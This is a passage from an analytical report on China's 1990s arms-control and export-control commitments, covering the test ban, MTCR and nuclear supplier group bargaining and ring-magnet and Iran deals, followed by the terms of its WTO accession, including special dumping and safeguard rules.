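Concern for status is the best-known explanation of the test-ban decision. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, distinguishes three ways that taking part in international institutions might change a government's behavior, a process often called socialization. Officials may copy a new group's routines before working out whether these serve them. They may seek approval and avoid shame without changing their opinions, which he calls social influence. Or other members may persuade them that a policy is right. Johnston treats the test ban as a case of social influence.

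Inside China, the military and the weapons laboratories argued that the country was "not technically ready" to stop nuclear testing. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a test ban would also encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leadership sided with the ministry. Gill and Medeiros add that the public case for signing was about China's national interests. This is evidence against the view that the top leaders had been persuaded of the merits of a ban, and it fits a government that still saw the value of testing but did not want to be the one that wrecked the treaty.

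Medeiros himself gives more weight to the United States. In his 2002 thesis, he argues that two decades of American incentives and threats taught Chinese officials to take proliferation seriously, although the results also depended on China's views, its administrative capacity and its other foreign-policy goals. The best evidence of American influence comes from exports. In 1995, for example, China told Washington under American pressure that it had cancelled the sale of two power reactors to Iran, although the NPT did not require it to do so.

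Rewards and penalties do less to explain why China signed the treaties themselves. The prospect of American reactors was one of several reasons for joining the NPT. There is little evidence that the United States gave China anything in return for signing the test ban. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, mentions a press report that the American defense secretary, William Perry, had offered technology for simulating tests on computers in exchange for a signature. That is thin evidence, and it doesn't show that China received anything. The clearest material penalty was a mild one from Japan, which cut its grants but left its much larger loans alone. China kept testing, though it may have called off one test in the autumn of 1995.

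The NPT and the chemical weapons convention did little to restrict China's military, which explains well why China joined them. The NPT let China keep its nuclear arsenal, and the chemical convention banned weapons China said it did not have. This explanation doesn't fit the test ban, which China signed even though its military objected that the treaty would harm it.

Even so, China may have given up less by signing than the military claimed. It had tested six times in two years. Its leaders had been saying since October 1993 that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, which gave the laboratories time to plan around the deadline. In 1999 the US Congress's Cox committee alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs. Beijing denied this and said it had mastered miniaturized warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros point out that either account would mean China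 was further along by 1996 than foreigners had assumed.

India refused to sign the test ban treaty, even though it had called for a ban since the 1950s, had taken part in the whole negotiation, and found refusing at least as embarrassing as China would have. India had tested only once, and the treaty would have frozen its program at an early stage. It differed from China in other ways, including its noisy public debate and long hostility to the NPT, but the contrast suggests that concern for reputation influences a government most when its most important military work is done. China's refusal to join talks on reducing nuclear arsenals fits this explanation, since joining could also have improved its image but would have required it to give up weapons.

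Growing expertise is the weakest of the four explanations as an independent cause. China did gain experts on these treaties, including Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel who wrote favorably about the NPT in 1990, called a test ban "an inevitable development" in 1994 and then helped negotiate its inspection rules. Having such experts in the military must have made it easier for the Foreign Ministry to answer the laboratories' arguments. But the ministry set up its arms-control department only in 1997, after China had signed all three treaties. According to a Carnegie Endowment study, top leaders made the NPT and test-ban decisions, and advice from below became more important over time. The experts probably influenced China's demands more than its decision to sign.

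Concern for its image therefore seems to have persuaded China to sign the test ban, but only once its laboratories had done much of what they wanted. That concern has not been enough to make China ratify the treaty, probably because the United States has not ratified it either, so holding out looks less bad than joining India in refusing to sign would have looked in 1996.

Better evidence would have to come from Chinese archives. If the laboratories had another series of tests ready in 1996 and the leadership cancelled it, then China gave up real military gains for its reputation. If the July test completed the laboratories' program, then China signed almost entirely because it had little to give up, and the argument inside the government was mostly about timing. Records of what American officials offered in private could also change the explanation, especially if they confirmed the story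 about simulation technology.

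## How did China bargain with the export-control groups?

The treaties China signed in the 1990s left open much of what it could sell abroad. Supplier governments settle those details in export-control groups, none of which China helped found. Members apply each group's guidelines and list of controlled goods through their own export laws.

These rules work badly if a major supplier ignores them. In 1985 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned President Reagan that "maverick" suppliers could undercut the rules and said China's past policies had been a cause for concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The members therefore wanted China to follow their rules, whether or not they wanted its help in writing them.

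| Group | What it covers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Nuclear exports, as the NPT requires | Member since 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear goods, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses | Member since 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | Applied in 2004, not admitted |
| Australia Group | Materials for chemical and biological weapons | Not a member |
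| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods | Not a member |

China belonged to neither the Australia Group nor the Wassenaar Arrangement when Kan (2012) reviewed its record for the US Congress in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, and there is no sign that it has joined either since. But the government said in a 2003 white paper that its control lists were almost the same as those of the Australia Group, the missile regime and the two nuclear groups. The comparison, as Kan reports it, did not include Wassenaar.

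### Missile promises in exchange for sanctions relief

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), set up in 1987, refuse almost all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. They also control parts and technology for such missiles. According to Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, the regime uses these limits because intelligence agencies thought a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kilograms, and because 300 kilometers was the range of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile.

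The regime has no penalties of its own, but American law requires sanctions on foreign firms that knowingly supply controlled items to such missile programs in countries outside the regime, unless the president waives them. The United States could therefore punish Chinese firms under rules that China had not written, and China could get the penalties lifted by making promises. The two governments made five deals between 1991 and 2000 that exchanged Chinese promises about exports for American concessions.

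| Date | What China promised | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To abide by the MTCR's guidelines and parameters | Waived sanctions imposed in June 1991 |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR limits | Waived sanctions imposed in August 1993 |
| May 1996 | Not to assist nuclear facilities without IAEA safeguards | Imposed no sanctions over the ring-magnet sale |
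| October 1997 | Not to start new nuclear projects in Iran | Put the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish a control list | Waived sanctions for past missile transfers and resumed licensing of satellite exports |

The first deal soon led to a dispute over the M-11, a missile China had built mainly for export. It reportedly flew 280 kilometers with an 800-kilogram payload, and China argued that this put it below the limit. The United States replied that a missile flies farther with a lighter load, so the M-11 would exceed 300 kilometers with a 500-kilogram payload. Wolfsthal writes that China knew the American interpretation when it made its promise, though its officials may never have explicitly accepted it.

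Kan cites later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, that China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. Two months earlier, President George H. W. Bush had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Wolfsthal suspects that the M-11 transfers were a response to that sale. Kan thinks China had probably already planned the delivery, which seems more likely given the short gap between the two events.

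When the United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993, it cited only missile parts. China's vice foreign minister, Liu Huaqiu, said that the 1992 promise had been "predicated on" the removal of the earlier sanctions and that China would now reconsider it, according to the Indian news agency PTI. Beijing saw the promise as part of a trade with Washington rather than a standing duty to the regime.

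In 1994 China accepted the American test of a missile's "inherent capability", which measures how far it could carry 500 kilograms, regardless of its advertised range. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) pointed out that China's flat ban on exports was stricter than the MTCR's "strong presumption of denial". But the ban applied only to complete missiles, and Chinese officials still did not say that it covered the M-11. American officials had earlier insisted that China follow all the regime's rules, including those on parts. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that they settled for "in-depth discussions" and that the satellite maker Hughes Aircraft, which wanted to do business with China again, welcomed the result.

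China made a wider promise in November 2000, saying it would not help "in any way" with such missiles and would license exports of parts as well. The United States announced at the same time that Chinese firms had transferred complete missiles, major subsystems or production facilities to Pakistan, and parts to Iran. It waived sanctions on the Chinese firms but imposed them on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers. The texts are in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000).

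China got the waiver immediately but took 21 months to publish the control list. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned another Chinese company for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. The two sides met in Beijing that October but made no progress, according to the Arms Control Association (2001). One problem was that China exempted deals it had signed before its November 2000 promise. In February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, said it should stop doing so. The rules China issued in August 2002 followed the MTCR's list but, as Kan notes, left out the strong presumption against exporting complete missiles.

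The United States obtained most of these promises by lifting penalties it had imposed itself. This required it to give up little, and it could reimpose the penalties if China broke its word. But China could expect relief for past sales whenever it made a new promise. Still, each missile promise was more specific than the one before, and the last led to a published regulation that foreign governments could cite when they complained.

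### Following the rules without a seat

In 2000, a reporter asked the State Department why China was copying part of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) instead of joining it. The department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, replied that admission required a consensus of the 32 members, and that what mattered was for China to control its exports.

With a seat, China could also block changes to the rules. According to Kan, American critics further objected that China would receive shared intelligence, escape certain American sanctions, and find it easier to buy missile technology. The United States would therefore have lost some of the leverage it had used to get China's promises. In favor of admission, the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* argued that membership would support the recent improvement in China's export controls and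 prevent backsliding.

In March 1998 a memo from the Clinton administration's National Security Council, later printed in the Washington Times, proposed supporting China's membership and allowing it more satellite launches in return for effective missile export controls. At the Beijing summit that June, China said only that it was "actively studying" whether to join.

By 2004 China wanted to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and it opened talks with the regime on 10 February, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. After a second round in June, China's Foreign Ministry said the regime's chairman had promised "positive consideration" of its application (Rediff, *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation*, 2004). But in September the United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for missile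 proliferation. When the 34 members met in Seoul in October, they did not agree to admit China or ten other countries that sought to join. An American official said members were worried about China's export controls and behavior: "They're not there yet" (Arms Control Association, *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004).

SpaceNews reported that the members avoided discussing China's application at their 2005 meeting. The United States continued to oppose it, citing China's "irregular enforcement" of its own rules. Other members also had reservations, but the American objection alone was enough to keep China out.

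China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in a 2011 summary that China has "borrowed" the guidelines and list of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) for its own regulations and has kept up a dialogue with the regime. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, last updated in April 2026, still describes China's membership application as under review.

### Five thousand ring magnets

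Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold about 5,000 ring magnets, reportedly for only $70,000, to a Pakistani laboratory run by A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. The magnets were for the top bearings of centrifuges, the tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it.

The Washington Times disclosed the sale in February 1996. American law could have required sanctions, and the US government suspended export financing for deals in China for a month while it decided whether to impose them. Broad sanctions would also have hurt Boeing and Westinghouse, which did business there.

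China argued that ring magnets were not on the "trigger list", the suppliers' list of goods whose export requires safeguards. The Americans agreed that the magnets were not listed, but said the spirit of the NPT ruled out anything that would help a country without nuclear weapons build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. China avoided sanctions by agreeing not to sell such magnets again and publicly promising, on 11 May, not to assist "unsafeguarded nuclear facilities".

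The newspaper described a broader pledge, to end cooperation with nuclear programs in states outside the NPT. Beijing can't have understood it that way, because China was building a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and continued the work. That reactor would be under IAEA safeguards, so the public promise didn't cover it.

The Clinton administration said it had no evidence that China's government had willfully helped Pakistan's weapons program. But CIA director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. A finding against the Chinese government would have made sanctions much harder to avoid.

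### The reactor agreement and Iran

The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985 that would let American companies sell reactors to China. China had "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on what it bought, Adelman told Reagan, so the agreement provided for visits and exchanges of information instead. Congress let the agreement take effect that December but barred exports until the president certified, among other things, that the visits and exchanges would ensure that China used American supplies only for peaceful purposes, and that China had given more information about its non-proliferation policy.

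Neither Reagan nor his successor gave the certification. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added another condition, a clear assurance that China was not helping any country without nuclear weapons to acquire them. President Clinton later told Congress that the long delay was mainly due to continuing contact between Chinese organizations and Pakistan's nuclear weapons program.

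In 1997 China asked for the agreement to take effect, and both governments wanted something to announce when President Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October. American reactor companies were lobbying for access to a market they thought might be worth $50 billion. Just before the summit, China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, gave Secretary of State Madeleine Albright a confidential letter promising no new nuclear projects in Iran. China would finish only two projects there, a small research reactor and a factory for the metal tubes that hold reactor fuel, neither of which worried American officials much.

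The most important project China gave up was a plant near Isfahan to turn uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich. China probably had reasons besides American pressure. Chinese officials had said in 1996 that Iran couldn't pay, and Israel, an important supplier to China's military, also objected to Chinese nuclear sales. Cancelling the project did not undo all of China's help, because China had already given Iran a blueprint for the plant.

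Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and Congress's review period ended on 18 March without a vote to block them. During the review, administration officials told senators that a Chinese state company had been negotiating in January to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical that can be used to make the same uranium gas. Beijing stopped the sale after Washington protested. The administration pointed out that the chemical was on the Australia Group's list and not on a nuclear one.

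China had to wait for some of what it wanted. The US Energy Department held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because the US government wanted a blanket promise that China would not pass the technology on, while China offered assurances case by case. The two governments settled the dispute in September 2003. Twenty-two years after the original agreement, in 2007, Westinghouse signed a contract for four reactors, announced at $8 billion.

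### A choice of nuclear groups

In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the Zangger Committee or the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Wolf, the State Department's top non-proliferation official, testified in 2004 that China chose the Zangger Committee because of the Chashma nuclear plant in Pakistan (*China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*).

The Zangger Committee interprets the export rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under its interpretation, if China sells a reactor to Pakistan, which is outside the treaty, inspections must cover that reactor and the nuclear material it uses or produces, but not Pakistan's other plants. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has required full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the buyer's country. Pakistan would not accept these because it had a weapons program. The NSG also sets conditions for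 guarding and re-exporting what is sold, and it has a separate list of dual-use goods.

China joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October 1997, two weeks before Jiang's summit. It also adopted nuclear export regulations with a list that was substantially the same as the NSG's. The Americans wanted a dual-use list before the summit too, but Chinese negotiators said that drafting one was complicated. Wolf's colleague Dick Stratford suggested using the NSG's, which the IAEA had already translated into Chinese. The negotiators said they could not slavishly copy other countries. China published its own dual-use list the next year, and the entries matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

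China had adopted most of the NSG's lists without accepting the condition that would have stopped its trade with Pakistan. By 2002 it was asking how the group treated contracts that a new member had signed before joining, and was told that they were exempt.

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004, and told the Americans it would make full-scope safeguards a condition of future sales. On 5 May it signed a contract to supply Pakistan with a second reactor at Chashma. Members of the US Congress objected to the sale at a hearing later that month. The committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, called China one of the world's "principal sinners" on proliferation, according to Boese's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, admitted that the administration had not seen the contract.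 He argued that the group's members could press China more effectively once it had joined, and that making admission depend on its missile and chemical exports as well would only end its cooperation on nuclear exports.

By mid-May, 30 of the group's 40 members had replied to China's application. Nine were in favor, and the 21 European Union members wanted to discuss it alongside the applications from Estonia, Lithuania and Malta, because Russia was hesitating over the two Baltic states. The group admitted all four countries on 28 May.

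The United States had told China it expected support for two proposals to tighten the group's rules, including a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to more countries. The Arms Control Association reported that existing members, including Argentina, Brazil and Russia, raised objections and that neither proposal won consensus at the same meeting.

In the same year, China joined the nuclear group but failed to get into the missile group. Its record explains much of the difference, since Wolf said most American sanctions on Chinese firms concerned missiles and chemicals. But the NSG also exempted old contracts, so China could join without giving up the second Chashma reactor, and the United States had been encouraging it to join for nine years.

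### Are the groups discriminatory?

Beijing's complaint that such groups are discriminatory is partly about who wrote the rules. Yanping Chen argued in 1994 that the disputes over the MTCR arose because China had been left out of the original talks. Wolfsthal replied that other countries had also been absent and now followed the rules. He also doubted that China's presence would have changed the limits, since the founders based them on the weight of a bomb and the range of the Scud.

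China has a better argument about what the rules cover. The MTCR restricts ballistic missiles, which China sold, and exempts manned aircraft, which the United States sold to Taiwan and many others. Wolfsthal himself called American policy on this "a clear double standard". In 2002 an unnamed Chinese official told the Associated Press that arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

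China also presents itself as a defender of poorer countries' access to technology. In its 2003 white paper, it stressed every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Access is a real concern for countries that import reactors, but defending it also suits a government that wants to export them.

The members reply that China's exports kept it out. The George W. Bush administration sanctioned Chinese organizations on 20 occasions, and about half of them were repeat offenders. Unfair rules are a poor excuse for breaking promises China made in exchange for sanctions relief, though they might have justified refusing to promise anything. The NSG also admitted China once its nuclear record improved, which suggests that these groups did not simply shut it out.

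Even so, members apply their rules selectively. In 2008 the NSG exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. China, a member since 2004, could have blocked the decision.

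## What did China pay to enter the WTO?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China four months after it applied, but entry into the trade system took 15 years and came on far more demanding terms. *Accession of the People's Republic of China to the World Trade Organization* (Stewart 2002), a study by an American trade lawyer, reports that China's schedules of market-opening commitments alone ran to more than 600 pages. Much of this was ordinary, since every entrant has to lower its trade barriers. But China also agreed that other members could treat its exports worse than anyone else's, and no earlier entrant had accepted anything comparable.

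### From resumption to application

China became an observer at the GATT in November 1984. SUNS reported that China had asked only to attend meetings, without giving up its legal claim, and that the United States apparently reserved its own position in reply. On 10 July 1986, China told the GATT that it would "seek the resumption of its status as a contracting party" and that it was prepared to negotiate, according to Mavroidis and Sapir (2019) in *China and the World Trade Organisation*.

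The working party studied China's trade system until the spring of 1989. Members still had doubts about how China set prices and whether it published all its trade rules, but they planned to start on the terms of entry in June. After the Tiananmen killings early that month, the participants decided that no useful work was possible. When they met again in December, they were also worried that China had recently cut imports and slowed its reforms, and they wanted to know whether this was a brief response to an overheated economy or a change of course. Stewart's chronology shows little further activity until 1992.

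That year the Communist Party adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy", and individual members began bargaining with China over access to its market. China had taken part in the negotiations that created the WTO and wanted to be an original member, which set a deadline of the start of 1995, when the WTO was due to replace the GATT. By the end of 1994 the two sides had agreed on parts of a draft protocol, including those on state trading, price controls and import licensing, but not on the whole. According to Fewsmith (1999), in *China and the WTO*, this was because American negotiators, under scrutiny from Congress, insisted on a "commercially viable" deal that would open China's market to American goods, while Premier Li Peng supported the Chinese ministries that resisted such a deal.

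Missing the deadline also ended the legal argument about resumption, because a latecomer to the WTO has to accede under Article XII of its founding agreement. China applied under that article on 7 December 1995. Its old claim survives only in the preamble to its accession protocol, which describes China as "an original contracting party" to the GATT (WTO, *Accession of the People's Republic of China*, 2001).

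It is hard to say how much the delay worsened China's terms. Some of the special rules for China were already in the 1994 draft. But China's exports grew from $72 billion in 1991 to $249 billion in 2000, which gave members more reason to demand protection from them.

### How one member's bargain reaches the rest

China negotiated separately with each member that asked to, and each member focused on the products its own exporters cared about. Under the WTO's most-favored-nation rule, China then had to give every member the best terms it had given any of them.

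Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States persuades China to cut its tariff on a machine from 20 percent to 10, and the European Union then gets it down to 8. China's WTO schedule records 8 percent, and a Kenyan exporter pays 8 percent too, even if Kenya never asked for a cut. Small members can therefore leave the hard bargaining to large ones. China also has a reason to resist each request, because it must extend any tariff concession to every member.

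By 1999 China had settled with 12 members, including Japan, South Korea and Australia (Lai 2001, *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA*). The American deal mattered most, and it covered more than tariffs. Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, found that the final protocol copied the American agreement's "Protocol language" almost word for word. So every member could use the import restrictions that the United States had negotiated for its own industries.

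### Seven months in 1999

Chinese sources told Fewsmith that President Clinton wrote to President Jiang Zemin three times between November 1998 and February 1999 to urge a deal. In late February an enlarged meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, apparently approved broad concessions. Zhu Rongji, who had replaced Li Peng as premier in 1998, arrived in the United States on 6 April with a better offer than American businesses had thought possible a few months earlier.

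Clinton's advisers disagreed about whether to accept China's offer. His foreign policy advisers and the US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, were in favor. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and the domestic advisers thought Congress would reject a deal that didn't protect unions and industries competing with China, and that a rejection would damage relations more than having no deal. Clinton sided with Rubin and the domestic advisers. He asked for longer protection for the American textile industry and more assurance against import surges, and China refused. The *Joint United States-China Statement* (1999), issued on 8 April, welcomed "significant progress" but announced no agreement.

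The US trade office then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions on its website. The office may have wanted to win support from American companies and stop China from backtracking, but the list also showed Zhu's opponents exactly what he had offered. Ministries that expected to lose from foreign competition complained, the minister responsible for telecommunications reportedly tried to resign, and online critics called Zhu a traitor. In May an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing did not accept that explanation, and the trade talks stopped for four months.

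Clinton had already changed his mind. On 13 April he telephoned Zhu and promised to get China into the WTO by the end of the year. He and Jiang agreed in September to resume talks, and the last round opened in Beijing on 10 November. It almost broke down twice before the two sides signed on 15 November.

Lai, who relies partly on press reports, describes three disputes in the final hours:

- The United States wanted foreign investors to be able to control telecommunications and insurance companies in China. In telecommunications the two sides settled on foreign stakes of 49 to 50 percent.
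- The United States threatened to abandon the deal if China kept its state monopoly on fertilizer sales. China kept it, and the Americans gave way.
- The United States wanted to keep its quotas on Chinese textiles until 2010, five years longer than WTO rules allowed. It dropped this demand but obtained special protection against surges in Chinese textile exports.

Fewsmith judged the November deal about as strong as the one Clinton had turned down in April. If so, the delay hurt Zhu's standing more than it hurt China's terms, although Clinton got some of the protection against imports he had asked for.

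The European Union reached its own agreement with China on 19 May 2000, but both the EU and the United States still had issues to settle with Beijing. USTR's *U.S. and China Reach Consensus on China's Accession to WTO* (2001) reports that the Americans settled theirs in June 2001. The European Commission's *EU and China hail finalisation of bilateral deal* (2001) announced that the Europeans had done the same on 20 June. The working party, which had met 38 times since 1987, finished in September. China became the WTO's 143rd member on 11 December 2001, ahead of Taiwan, as Beijing had required.

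### What China got of what it asked for

China got only the line in the preamble on resumption, but it got everything it wanted on permanent normal trade relations with the United States. "Normal trade relations" is the American name for most-favored-nation treatment. China already had this status, but the United States had to renew it every year, and Congress used each renewal to debate human rights, religious freedom and the trade deficit. President George W. Bush made the status permanent from 1 January 2002.

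It is less clear what China gave up on developing-country status. WTO members decide for themselves whether to call themselves developing, so China and the other members negotiated over which of the special rights for developing countries it could use. China claimed all of them, according to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China* (2001). Some members replied that China's size, rapid growth and changing economy called for "a pragmatic approach", with its rights decided separately for each agreement.

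Lai reports that the American negotiators accepted China's position on its developing-country status on 12 November 1999, but this gained China little in the final text. The protocol does not describe China as a developing country, although Stewart notes that the same is true of nearly every entrant's protocol, with Mexico's the only known exception. China also gave up the extra time that developing countries had to end export subsidies and certain conditions on foreign investment. Weinian Hu argues in *China as a WTO developing member, is it a problem?* that China did not join as a developing country at all. In September 2025 China announced that it would no longer seek special treatment as a developing country in WTO agreements (Moritsugu and Keaten, 2025, *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs*, Associated Press).

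China's limit on farm support was a compromise between the limits for developed and developing countries. When WTO members add up their trade-distorting farm subsidies, they may leave out small amounts, up to 5 percent of the value of production for developed countries and 10 percent for developing ones. China's limit is 8.5 percent. It applies separately to each crop and to general support for agriculture. If China's wheat harvest is worth 200 billion yuan, the government can spend up to 17 billion on this kind of support for wheat, compared with 20 billion under the usual developing-country limit.

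Those figures understate the difference. Developing countries can normally leave certain investment and input subsidies for farmers out of the calculation, but China agreed to include them. It also has no allowance for trade-distorting support above the threshold.

### Opening the Chinese market

China promised to cut its average tariff from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent by 2010, according to the Chinese government white paper *China and the World Trade Organization*. The average fell from 14.8 percent to 8.9 percent on manufactured goods and from 23.2 percent to 15.2 percent on farm goods. Some industries kept much more protection than others. The China Economic Review's *Specific WTO commitments on goods and services* lists tariff ceilings of up to 65 percent for farm products, with cereals among the highest, and up to 47 percent for industrial goods, with photographic film and cars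 at the top.

Most of the reduction came before entry. Lai writes that China lowered its average tariff from 43 percent to 17 in four rounds between 1996 and 1999. If the two sources measured the average in the same way, about five sixths of the fall from 43 percent to 9.8 came before China joined. China made these earlier cuts partly to advance the negotiations, but it could have reversed them. Its WTO commitments cap its tariffs, and it can't raise those caps without negotiating compensation for the members affected.

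China agreed to open 100 service sub-sectors in nine broad categories by 2007, according to a commerce ministry spokesman in China Daily's *China's overall tariff level at 7.4 pct in 2021*. Opening a sub-sector often meant allowing partial foreign ownership. Foreign life insurers, for example, could own half of a joint venture.

China also promised to change how it ran its economy. Before accession, only about 35,000 Chinese companies had the right to import and export. China agreed to extend that right to every company within three years, except for goods such as grain, tobacco and oil that it reserved for state traders. It also agreed to let markets set prices outside a short list of goods and services, to stay out of the commercial decisions of state-owned firms, and to stop requiring technology transfer as a condition for approving investments or imports. It would answer inquiries about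 its trade rules within 30 days, or 45 in exceptional cases, and translate all its trade laws and regulations into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after they took effect.

WTO rules generally leave members free to tax exports, but Section 11.3 of China's accession protocol bans China from doing so, with no end date. The exceptions are taxes on products listed in an annex and ordinary fees for services. For most products, China gave up a tax that can help a country's manufacturers by keeping raw materials cheap at home. If a metal sells for 100 abroad and the government takes 20 on each export, the producer earns 80 from a foreign sale and will accept about 80 from a local factory. The local factory then pays about a fifth less than its foreign competitors.

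### How members may treat China's exports and subsidies

The terms discussed so far mostly restrict what China does at its border or in its economy. Several others give importing countries more freedom to restrict Chinese goods. At the annual reviews, members could question China about all its commitments.

| Term | What it allows or requires | The usual rule | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10.2, subsidies | Members may act against subsidies that go mainly to state firms | The subsidy must favor particular firms or industries | No end date |
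| Section 15, dumping | Members may disregard Chinese prices and costs | Importers normally use the exporter's home price | One provision after 15 years |
| Section 16, trade safeguard | Members may restrict a surge from China alone | Restrictions apply to imports from all members | After 12 years |
| Section 18, reviews | Nine reviews of China's compliance in ten years | A trade policy review every two, four or six years | Year 10 at the latest |
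| Textile safeguard | Members may cap the growth of Chinese textile imports | No such caps after the old quotas end in 2005 | 31 December 2008 |

**Subsidies to state firms.** A government can normally put an extra duty on subsidized imports only if the subsidy is "specific", meaning that it favors particular companies or industries. Suppose a Chinese program offers cheap loans to firms in every industry, and state-owned firms receive most of the money. China could argue under the ordinary rules that the program is too general to count, but under section 10.2 it is specific because state firms are the main recipients. Section 15(b), a related provision that also has no end date, lets investigators measure the benefit against conditions outside China if Chinese interest rates or prices are not a suitable guide.

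**Dumping.** A company dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually the price in its home market. The importing country may then charge a duty of up to the difference, if the imports injure its own industry. Suppose a Chinese firm sells a product for 80 at home and 75 abroad. The dumping margin, as a share of the export price, is

(80 − 75) ÷ 75 = 6.7%.

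Under section 15, the importing country could reject the home price of 80 unless the Chinese producers could "clearly show" that market conditions prevailed in their industry. It could use the price in a third country instead. If that price was 120, the margin became

(120 − 75) ÷ 75 = 60%.

The firm's prices are the same in both calculations. But a 6.7 percent duty raises the price of its product at the border from 75 to 80, while a 60 percent duty raises it to 120, which may well end the trade. The duty also depends on which third country is chosen. If the product sold there for 75 or less, there would be no dumping margin.

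Section 15 allows this treatment because a home price of 80 means little if the government sets it or supplies the firm with cheap energy and credit. But the method replaces one doubtful price with another, since the third country may have higher wages or less competition. Section 15 mostly continued what importers were already doing. By the end of 1998, 23 countries had opened 327 dumping cases against Chinese goods, according to Lai, and they could use stricter methods because China was outside the WTO. Members later disagreed about how the expiry of one provision in December 2016 affected the rest of the section.

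The trade safeguard in Section 16 let a member restrict Chinese imports that were rising rapidly and causing or threatening "material injury" to its producers. The WTO's ordinary safeguard requires "serious injury," a higher standard, and applies to imports from all countries. The member first had to consult China, but if they did not agree within 60 days, it could impose the restriction by itself.

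Other members could then restrict the same goods to keep them from being diverted into their own markets. If the United States limited Chinese steel pipe and the pipe began arriving in Canada, Canada could limit it too, without showing that its own producers had suffered. China worried that governments with little experience of this mechanism would abuse it, and won some procedural protections, including a public investigation, a chance for importers and exporters to be heard, and normally a year's wait before a second investigation of the same product.

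The textile safeguard worked even faster. A member that believed Chinese textiles were disrupting its market could ask for consultations, and as soon as China received the request, it had to cap shipments at 7.5 percent above a recent 12-month total, or 6 percent for wool. The member had to provide data with its request, but the limit applied before anyone had tested its claim. Each restriction lasted up to a year, and the member could then apply again.

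To join, China accepted special reviews by sixteen WTO committees and councils, followed by the General Council. They were to examine its compliance every year for eight years and once more by the tenth year. A country with China's share of world trade would normally be reviewed every four years, and those reviews are meant to explain a member's policies, not to enforce its obligations. Qin says the United States was mainly responsible for the special reviews.

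### Were the terms unfair?

Qin, a law professor at Wayne State University, objects to both the content of these rules and the way members made them. WTO members have different tariffs, but they are supposed to follow the same rules of conduct. But Article XII puts no limit on the terms of entry, so members could bargain over the rules themselves. The other 15 governments that joined between 1995 and 2002 had protocols with a main text of no more than two standard pages. China's had 11 pages, nine annexes and 143 paragraphs incorporated from the working party's report.

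She distinguishes WTO-plus obligations, which require more of China than the ordinary rules do, from "WTO-minus" terms, which reduce China's rights and loosen the limits on other members. The special rules on dumping, safeguards and subsidies are WTO-minus. She found no explanation in the hundreds of pages of accession documents for why China needed different treatment. She infers that the real reason was China's importance in world trade, and asks how large a country has to be before members may write special rules for it.

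Qin's criticism is convincing for some terms. Many developing countries had opaque regulations and weak courts, but only China had to accept such detailed duties on both. The 90-day translation rule was nearly impossible to meet for a government issuing hundreds of new national and local measures each year, and Qin predicted that China would break it. The textile safeguard applied to Chinese textiles regardless of any state involvement.

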